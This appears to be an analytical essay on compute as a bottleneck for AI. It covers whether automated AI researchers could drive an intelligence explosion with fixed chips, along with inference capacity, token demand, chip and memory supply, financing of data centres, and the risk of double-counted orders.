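The compute required is also rising. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the compute used for experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent range 1.9 to 3.4). Barnett projects that the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The compute for frontier training runs has grown faster still, at fivefold a year. If both trends are right, the compute for published experiments has fallen by about half each year relative to that for the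 largest models, while researchers have kept finding useful methods.

### How far researchers can replace compute

A laboratory short of chips could hire more people, or run more AI systems, to think harder about which experiments deserve the chips. How much this helps depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with this formula:

Y = [0.5 · K^p + 0.5 · L^p]^(1/p)

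Here Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. All three start at 1. The number p determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). If the elasticity is 2 and compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company minimizing its costs will use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. If the elasticity is 0, the company will keep the same ratio of compute to researchers whatever the prices, much as a bus company needs one driver per bus however cheap buses become.

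Now hold compute at 1 and add researchers. With p = −1, the formula becomes

Y = 2L / (L + 1).

Ten times as many researchers give 20/11, or 1.82 times the output, and no number of researchers can give more than 2. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches

Y = √(K · L).

Ten times as many researchers then give 3.16 times the output, and there is no ceiling.

| p | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 1,000 times | Ceiling |
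|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| near 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

The formula can also be used to identify a bottleneck, by calculating how much a small increase in each input raises output. At the start, one percent more of either input raises output by half a percent. With p = −1 and ten times the researchers, one percent more compute raises output by 0.91 percent, while one percent more research labour raises it by only 0.09 percent, so compute has become the bottleneck. With p near 0, one percent more of either input still raises output by half a percent, however many researchers there are.

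### Could AI researchers manage with the chips they have?

The question matters most if AI systems take over AI research. Better systems could then find better algorithms, which would produce still better systems, and progress might speed up sharply without new hardware. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks a shortage of compute might not prevent this. His case depends on three premises: that AI would supply an enormous amount of research labour, that this labour would improve algorithms faster than new ideas become harder to find, and that a fixed supply of compute for experiments would not cancel the gain.

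The first premise is the easiest to accept, provided that AI systems become good enough researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many such researchers OpenAI could run. Their co-authors include Davidson and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and an AI system writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and that OpenAI would use all its chips for running models on this work.

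For the second premise, Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, r. Doubling research effort eventually makes software 2^r times as good. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, the supply of research labour grows faster than ideas become harder to find, so progress accelerates. The central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1.

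Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A, given research effort E, as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ,

where λ describes the gain from more effort, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If research effort grows in proportion to A, the yearly percentage growth of A is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

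This calculation ignores compute for experiments, and the result can change completely when compute is fixed. If compute and labour matter equally and p is near 0, so that there is no ceiling, research effort grows only with the square root of A. Growth is then proportional to A^(0.70 − 1.01), or A^(−0.31), and each doubling takes about 24 percent longer than the one before. On these figures, progress would speed up only if labour's weight in the formula were more than 72 percent instead of 50. A shortage of compute could therefore prevent an explosion even without a hard limit on the pace of research.

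The estimates of r may also be too high for a world with fixed compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, and that some algorithmic gains depended on that growth.

Davidson's argument therefore depends mainly on his third premise. In a post he quotes, Epoch AI had argued against this premise using an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to p of about −0.4. At that value, even unlimited numbers of perfect researchers could make software progress at most about six times faster. Other estimates of p from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

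Davidson gives several reasons to think AI research differs from manufacturing. The manufacturing studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change it a thousandfold or more. The studies also tend to find easier substitution over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks. Finally, the studies measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could also become smarter and think faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every colleague were as good as the best one.

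These are good reasons to distrust the estimate from manufacturing, but they don't give a better one. Davidson gets his own range, p between −0.2 and 0, largely from judging that a maximum speed-up below 10× is implausible and one below 30× is somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help: run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. Someone who finds a maximum of 5× plausible has no reason to accept his range, and Davidson admits that a sceptic could hold that view.

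He adds that in the formula, the weakest part of research limits the whole. AI might have several routes to improvement, such as better tools around a model or better training data, and only one of them would have to work without large experiments. This helps his case if at least one such route allows enough improvement. Some clearly don't, since a program that already uses 50 percent of its chips' speed can at most become twice as fast.

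### Experiments at full size

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments and the amount of research labour then both grow along with A. In the calculation above, this makes research effort proportional to A again, and progress accelerates.

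The objection is that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company usually uses the saved compute to train a more capable model. An experiment at a tenth of that model's size takes as much compute as before, so the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run stays the same.

Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has already fallen without stopping progress. At recent growth rates, about 3.3-fold a year for AI chips and fivefold for the largest training runs, the number of frontier-size runs that all the world's chips could support falls by about a third each year. Leading companies have taken a growing share of those chips, though, so their own capacity may have fallen less. Compute for experiments was also still growing in absolute terms, so the past decade is good evidence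 that researchers can manage with experiments that are smaller relative to the largest training runs, but weaker evidence that they could manage if compute for experiments stopped growing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in what companies buy. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this time. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. In symbols, the elasticity σ is the slope in

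ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant.

Their estimate is 2.58, well above 1. If it is right, AI researchers could replace a great deal of compute, and an explosion would be possible.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at frontier size instead of operations. The price of an operation has fallen, but the price of a frontier-size experiment has risen several-fold a year because the models have grown so much. Even so, companies didn't shift from these experiments towards researchers. With this measure, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

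| Data used | Elasticity, counting compute | Elasticity, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The right-hand column fits Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in every test. The last estimate in the left-hand column does not, because it is below 1, the range where compute eventually sets a ceiling, although its margin of error includes 1.

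Both columns have a more serious weakness. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company and year. The near-zero estimate therefore comes entirely from how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, with no independent information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

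Even with better data, the choice between the two columns would depend on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If the laboratory with 100 ideas could trust its tests at a twentieth of full size, it could skip the final round of tests and cut its research compute from 1.6 final runs to 0.6. Scaling laws already allow some predictions of this kind. But each improvement in prediction reduces compute only once. If models kept growing on a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have to predict from ever smaller fractions of the final size, and AI systems might or might not learn to do that. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask companies for more data.

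Davidson concludes that there is a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He expects compute to matter little in the early stages, since values of p between −0.2 and 0 give similar results at first. However, the table of ceilings suggests that the difference appears fairly early. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 10 times faster at p = −0.2 and 32 times faster near 0.

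### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the whole formula. They ask whether today's AI improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithms > 1.

They take the return to research as 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year while the staff and compute devoted to research have also grown about threefold. For the third number they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its relationship to training compute implies a value of 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle number then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make research more than about 15 percent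 more productive.

Almost nobody has measured this directly, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

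4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9 percent a point. The feedback is therefore too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold instead of fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. In a wider survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point.

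The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithms improving threefold a year, but Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research inputs grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so Anthropic's 9 percent would be enough. Slower algorithmic progress would raise the threshold. The calculation is useful for deciding what companies should measure, but it can't rule out that the loop is already strong enough.

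The average over 16 points also doesn't show that the latest models have probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect this trend to continue, but they list compute among the main reasons the feedback might weaken again. If AI systems produce ideas faster than the company can test them, each additional point of ability adds less to research than the last.

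Acceleration could also come in spurts. If two processes use equal amounts of training compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the compute saved to half the total, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process.

A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but they would address the effect of adding researchers or compute, which figures on total spending do not measure.

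### Competition for chips inside the laboratories

Until somebody runs such a survey, the closest evidence is what researchers do when they can't get compute. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that Andrew Dai left Google's AI laboratory after deciding he would never get enough compute there to build AI that understood images better. He had photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning, but neither it nor rival models could answer. Current and former employees said that chips went mainly to high-priority projects such as improving Gemini, and that researchers sometimes felt they were losing out to paying customers. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs against long-term research.

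Seniority doesn't guarantee chips either. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report of 9 October 2026, says Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. According to people familiar with the matter, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process to move compute to projects he considers important. The report also says Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, has expressed frustration at how little compute goes to long-term research.

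These accounts are good evidence that Google has more ideas than it has the compute to test. They are weaker evidence about the overall pace of progress, because the chips one team loses go to another project, which may have been the better one. The price Google paid for Shazeer also suggests that it considers exceptional researchers scarce. And the lack of compute for long-term research may have an effect that won't show up for years, if the neglected projects include an advance as important as the Transformer.

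Research labour is becoming more plentiful. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day. Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and all these figures come from a company that sells the AI being measured. But if the figures are even roughly right, research labour at Anthropic has grown much faster than its staff.

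AI can also help choose experiments, the part of research that a chip shortage hurts most. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Better choices mean fewer wasted training runs, so some of the new AI labour may replace compute.

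AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and those chips can't be used at the same time to test the systems' ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

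## Cheaper AI and the shortage of computing capacity

A better algorithm lets a company answer the same question with less compute, which makes the answer cheaper. People buy more of most things when the price falls. If the price of a task falls to a tenth and people use it 30 times as much, spending triples. Economists call this increase in use the rebound effect. When it is strong enough to raise the total use of a resource, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed it with coal.

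The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. If ε stays the same throughout, cutting the price by a factor of k multiplies use by k^ε and spending by k^(ε − 1). For a tenfold price cut:

| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
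| 1.48 | 30 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

The amount of computing can grow faster than spending. If the price of a task falls to a tenth and people run 30 times as many tasks, spending triples. The number of operations also triples if the price fell because a new algorithm needs only a tenth of the operations per task, but it grows 30-fold if the price fell because chips became cheaper.

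### What DeepSeek did to the demand for chips

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier model V3, and some commentators concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips. *DeepSeek-R1*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, relays the claim that the billions of dollars' worth of hardware on order had become unnecessary. The post compares the situation with the Exascale Computing Project, which prepared software for a new generation of American supercomputers. The project's scientists made some programs at least 60 times faster, and three of the supercomputers still went into service.

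DeepSeek achieved a real saving in computing with V3 by making a model with few active weights perform well. V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion. The two models trained on about the same amount of text. At six FLOP per weight and token, V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama's took 3.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as much. Brookings points out that V3 has more weights in total, so size can't explain the difference, but the number of weights in use accounts for nearly all of it.

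An essay from Epoch AI, written soon after R1 came out, argues that such savings would raise spending on compute. A method that saves compute also lets a developer get more from the largest run it can afford, which makes that run a better investment. According to the essay, V3's main innovations should help even at unprecedented scale. Cheaper AI can also take over work that people or other software now do, and the more easily it can replace them, the more of the money now spent on them goes to AI.

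The essay also calls V3 an ordinary case of a long trend, in which the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. At that rate a tenfold saving takes about two years, but V3 came out only about five months after Llama 3.1. So either DeepSeek was ahead of the trend or Meta was behind it. Rohin Shah remarked that Llama 3.1 made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute, which suggests Meta was at least partly behind.

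Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had responded to the worries about DeepSeek by citing the Jevons paradox. The essay reaches a similar conclusion but calls the analogy misleading. Most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total energy use even after the rebound. More efficient cars have mostly just saved their owners money, while more efficient water use has often raised consumption. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2025) used the example of steel, which became cheap with the Bessemer process, after which consumption soared and total spending on it eventually rose. Because there are examples on both sides, the history of other industries can't settle what will happen with AI.

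Computers are a closer comparison, and their history is also mixed. The cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of the economy in 2000, then shrank as a share after the dot-com crash, even though computing kept getting cheaper. The essay suggests that the market was saturated, because a second phone adds little for someone who already has one. The same could happen to AI if it stalled at the level of chatbots. If AI could do most human work, however, spending on computing hardware could rise a hundredfold, from about 0.6 percent of the American economy towards the 60 percent that goes to workers. The 60 percent figure depends on abilities that AI didn't have when the essay appeared, so it is no guide to spending over the next few years.

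By June 2026, the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year. The expectation that DeepSeek would reduce total spending was therefore wrong, at least for this period. But the figures don't show that DeepSeek's efficiency caused the increase, because the companies were already planning to spend more, and nobody knows what they would have spent without V3 and R1.

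### How much cheaper AI has become

Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. Epoch AI reported in a review of its work from 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Its estimates of the yearly fall range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), MIT researchers instead measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the best models became more expensive to run on the same tests.

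A model that is cheaper per token can be more expensive per task. GPT-5.5 costs about $30 per million output tokens, 7.5 times as much as Kimi K2.6 at $4. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-5.5 therefore costs 3 cents, but if Kimi needed 10,000 tokens to reach an equally good answer, that answer would cost 4 cents. If Kimi also got the answer wrong more often, the user would pay for several attempts and someone would have to catch the mistakes.

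Prices are also an imperfect measure of compute, because they include profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for its GPT models and that Kimi's developer sells at close to cost. If so, serving GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much per token as serving Kimi.

The largest estimates are also a poor guide to people's bills because they track the price of matching an old model, while many users switch to a better one as soon as it comes out. GPT-4o cost four to six times less per token than GPT-4 had at launch, but the main ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions have mostly stayed at the same price. The companies have also added more expensive plans, such as a $200 one for ChatGPT.

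### How many tokens the chips can produce

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate starts from the 72-chip rack described earlier and scales it up to all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate divides each request into two stages because a different part of the chip limits each one.

In the first stage, the model processes all 8,000 tokens of the prompt together, so the chips fetch each weight from memory once and use it many times. For Kimi K2.6, fetching the weights takes about 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch of users, while the arithmetic takes one millisecond per user. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes more than 100 times as long as the fetching, so calculation speed limits this stage.

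In the second stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Kimi's trillion weights take up half a byte each, or 500 gigabytes, and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second. One pass through the weights therefore takes 500 / 576,000 seconds, about 0.87 milliseconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 passes. For every token, the rack also reads about 280 megabytes of cache for each user, which stores intermediate results about the text so far. Memory traffic limits this stage, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* also explains.

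A technique for compressing the cache, one of the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3, eliminates much of this traffic for Kimi. It roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to relate each new token to earlier text, but this is worthwhile because the chips have spare arithmetic capacity while generating text.

After correcting for the inefficiencies of real hardware, Epoch AI estimates that a rack of the older Blackwell chips, the GB200, can write 400,000 tokens a second. The 27,000 racks of this type come to about 11 billion. Adding 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 brings the total to about 20 billion. Longer prompts reduce it sharply:

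| Prompt length | Typical use | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Coding with agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long coding sessions | 0.5 billion |

These figures are for the end of 2025. They leave out the 60 percent of the world's AI computing power that isn't in Blackwell chips, but they also assume that every Blackwell chip is used only to serve users. These two simplifications may roughly cancel. About 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to inference, and if that share held everywhere, the chips serving users would have about as much computing power as all the Blackwell chips together. But other companies may divide their chips quite differently, and older chips are less efficient at serving users.

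The estimate for long sessions is the least certain. Epoch AI assumes that the chips read all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every request, and the arithmetic for this grows with the square of the length. But a coding agent usually sends the same text again and again with small additions. SemiAnalysis, which measures how real systems perform, describes "extremely high prefix reuse" in this kind of work. A provider that keeps the cache from the last request can skip most of the reading, and could then serve many more tokens than the table suggests. Caching reduces the arithmetic but uses more memory, and long conversations fill up the fast memory next to the chips, so some of the data has to go to slower memory.

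### When demand would catch up

Nobody publishes total demand for tokens at a given quality and price, so Epoch AI estimates it from figures for the number of tokens processed. Google claims to process 1.2 billion tokens a second. If eight in nine of these are in prompts, its models generate about 130 million output tokens a second. The newsletter Exponential View puts the world total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. At the same ratio, about 570 million of those would be output tokens. In the spring of 2026, the world's chips could therefore have served all existing requests of ordinary length with a model as large as Kimi K2.6.

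Epoch AI also asks what would happen if other software engineers used AI as heavily as those at two large companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. Some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, so

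30 million × 0.47 × 1 million = 14 trillion tokens a day,

or roughly 0.2 billion a second at Meta's rate. At Apple's rate it is about 4 billion. The chips can write 6 billion a second for prompts of 25,000 tokens, so this demand would take up between a thirtieth and two thirds of their capacity.

Capacity for a fixed model is growing about 3.4-fold a year, and the token counts from Google and Exponential View have been growing about tenfold. If demand D and capacity C keep growing at the yearly rates g_D and g_C, demand catches up after

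t = ln(C / D) / ln(g_D / g_C) years.

If demand starts at a quarter of capacity, it would catch up in ln 4 / ln(10 / 3.4), or 1.3 years. Capacity for agents may be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which have improved a great deal in newer hardware.

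| Demand at the start, as a share of capacity | Years to catch up, capacity growing 3.4-fold | Years to catch up, capacity growing 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One thirtieth | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| One quarter | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Two thirds | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The dates would be slightly later than the table suggests, because the capacity figures are for the end of 2025 and most of the demand figures are from spring 2026.

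The result depends even more on how fast demand grows. If demand for a model of Kimi's size grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it takes 3.6 years to rise from a quarter of capacity to all of it, or nearly 17 years if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. There are good reasons to doubt the tenfold figure. The token counts combine prompts with answers and tiny models with enormous ones, and Google's include the summaries that appear above search results. Price changes also affect the counts. Apple's $300 is what some engineers may spend, and many probably spend less.

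The counts have another weakness as a measure of demand, because they record only tokens that companies have already served, and these can't outgrow capacity for long. If served tokens grew tenfold a year while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of 2.9 must have come from sources such as smaller models, more efficient serving or previously idle chips. Epoch AI suspects that smaller and more efficient models supplied much of it. If models keep improving at that pace, the total could keep growing tenfold a year without a general shortage, and any shortage would mainly affect people who want the largest models.

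On the other hand, some of the heaviest users are increasing their use much faster than tenfold a year. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at ordinary customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Use can't keep growing at that rate, which would be a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it shows how far demand can grow when people find AI useful and don't have to pay for it themselves.

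### Rationing

Companies short of capacity can raise prices or limit use. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. OpenAI closed Sora partly to free chips for other products. A quota alone is not strong evidence of a shortage, because many customers pay a fixed monthly fee and extra requests cost them nothing. A provider would probably need some limit even if it had plenty of chips. Limits that apply only at peak hours are better evidence, since they suggest that the chips are fully used at those hours but not at others.

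Anthropic's search for more chips is stronger evidence of a shortage. According to Stratechery, it agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, which also owns a competing AI developer. The deal covered more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within a month, whereas a new data centre takes one to two years or more to build.

### What holds back the supply of chips

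Sales of AI chips are still growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. As new chips come to make up most of the total, its growth should approach the growth of sales. If capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, demand that started at a quarter of capacity and grew tenfold in a year would match it by the end of that year.

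The supply of computing power shows some signs of growing faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, because it shipped about 65 percent more chips and the chips were more powerful. Nvidia had only just begun to ship its next generation, so part of the recent slowdown may be a pause between products. But in November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply.

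An AI chip needs fast memory as well as the parts that calculate, so a memory shortage can delay the production of AI chips even when the calculating parts are plentiful. Memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of a chip's components by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The shortage extends to ordinary computer memory. Micron, one of the few large producers, has already signed contracts for more than three quarters of its deliveries for fiscal 2027 and won't predict when supply will meet demand, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, also says demand is outpacing supply. Coherent, which makes optical parts for moving data, has filled nearly all its capacity for 2027, and some customers are booking for 2028. These claims come from companies that benefit if customers believe supplies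 are short, but the signed contracts are firmer evidence than the forecasts.

A finished chip also needs a building and an electricity supply. There are few places where developers can build quickly, because a site needs land, permits and a large grid connection. Anthropic is using five sites from several developers so that work can proceed on all of them at once. This shortens the wait for a large amount of capacity, but each site still has to get its power and equipment.

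### Small models and home computers

A lot of AI work doesn't need the best model. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a customer who can wait a few months can often get the same ability from a cheaper provider. Suppose 80 percent of all tokens move to a model that needs a tenth as much compute per token. The total compute falls to

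0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

of what it was, a saving of about 3.6 times. With demand growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, this puts off the shortage by about 14 months. To put it off again, users would have to move to still smaller models. The 20 percent of tokens that stay with the large model now take up more than 70 percent of the remaining compute, so the second saving would have to come mostly from the hardest work.

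Some people expect to run small models on their own computers and avoid data centres. In an interview reported in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, Sam Altman objects that this wastes scarce memory, because a home computer might use it only 5 percent of the time. A data centre that used the same memory 60 percent of the time would get twelve times as much work from it. Hundreds of users on a rack can also share one copy of a model's weights, while every home computer needs its own. Altman sells AI from data centres and so has an interest in this argument, but the arithmetic is sound for memory that would have to be bought specially. The argument is less convincing for memory that people already own and would otherwise leave idle.

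### Whether money will run out

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. According to an article in The Information, capital has overtaken compute as the main bottleneck in the expansion of AI. The article introduces a panel of executives whose companies borrow heavily to build data centres, so they know the problem well but see it from the borrower's side. But a lack of money, like a lack of electricity, limits the supply of compute without making more compute less useful.

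Anthropic had little trouble borrowing in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company owns the machines, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the payments to repay the loans. Another $15.2 billion is for data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts. Together, the machines and data centres come to roughly $45 billion of debt per gigawatt, close to Huang's figure.

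Anthropic could borrow so much partly because its suppliers share the risk. If it stops paying for the machines, Broadcom covers some of the lenders' losses, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Google has made a similar promise about the rent on the data centres. Lenders with Broadcom's protection accept 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of the debt, while those without it want 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. Part of this difference arises because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

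Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading developers. The evidence supports this for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The conclusion is less convincing for companies that rent out chips without a fast-growing AI business of their own. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, and its chief executive has said it won't expand at any cost. IREN's net debt rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and its share price fell by 42 percent in a month. Epoch AI published its analysis in August, before AI shares fell that autumn. A long fall could make lenders more cautious even with the strongest developers.

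### Orders that may be counted twice

Altman has also given a reason to doubt forecasts of demand. At an event run by the news outlet Semafor on 16 November 2026, he warned that many suppliers were planning around the same few buyers, according to Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI*. A Chinese financial news report, 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), quotes him as saying that for a long time there was basically only one supplier of AI chips, so anyone estimating the industry's demand could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to buy. Now, he said, there are several suppliers, and each assumes that OpenAI will buy all its chips.

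Suppose OpenAI intends to buy a million chips, and three manufacturers each expect to sell it a million. Each manufacturer's plan is believable, but together they order enough memory and factory space for three million chips. A memory producer that adds up its customers' forecasts will count OpenAI's demand three times. Altman had reportedly told Samsung's managers a few days earlier that part of the AI demand for memory had been counted twice (Dobler, 2026, *Altman warnt Samsung vor doppelt gezählter KI-Nachfrage*).

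The warning calls for some caution because OpenAI, as a very large buyer, could get better prices from suppliers who feel less sure of their orders. But the mechanism is plausible, and it makes full order books for 2027 and 2028 weaker evidence of a long shortage, since they may include chips and parts for data centres that won't be built in time. The warning has much less bearing on the present. Altman said that supply still lagged behind current demand, and token counts and peak-hour quotas don't depend on manufacturers' forecasts. He also expects the need for compute to keep growing in the long run.

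The suppliers that help pay for the expansion have the most to lose if the forecasts are wrong. Companies that Nvidia has backed may provide about a quarter of its revenue next year, and Broadcom has promised to cover losses on systems that contain the chips it supplies. If customers need less compute than expected, these suppliers could lose new orders and also lose money on what they have already sold.
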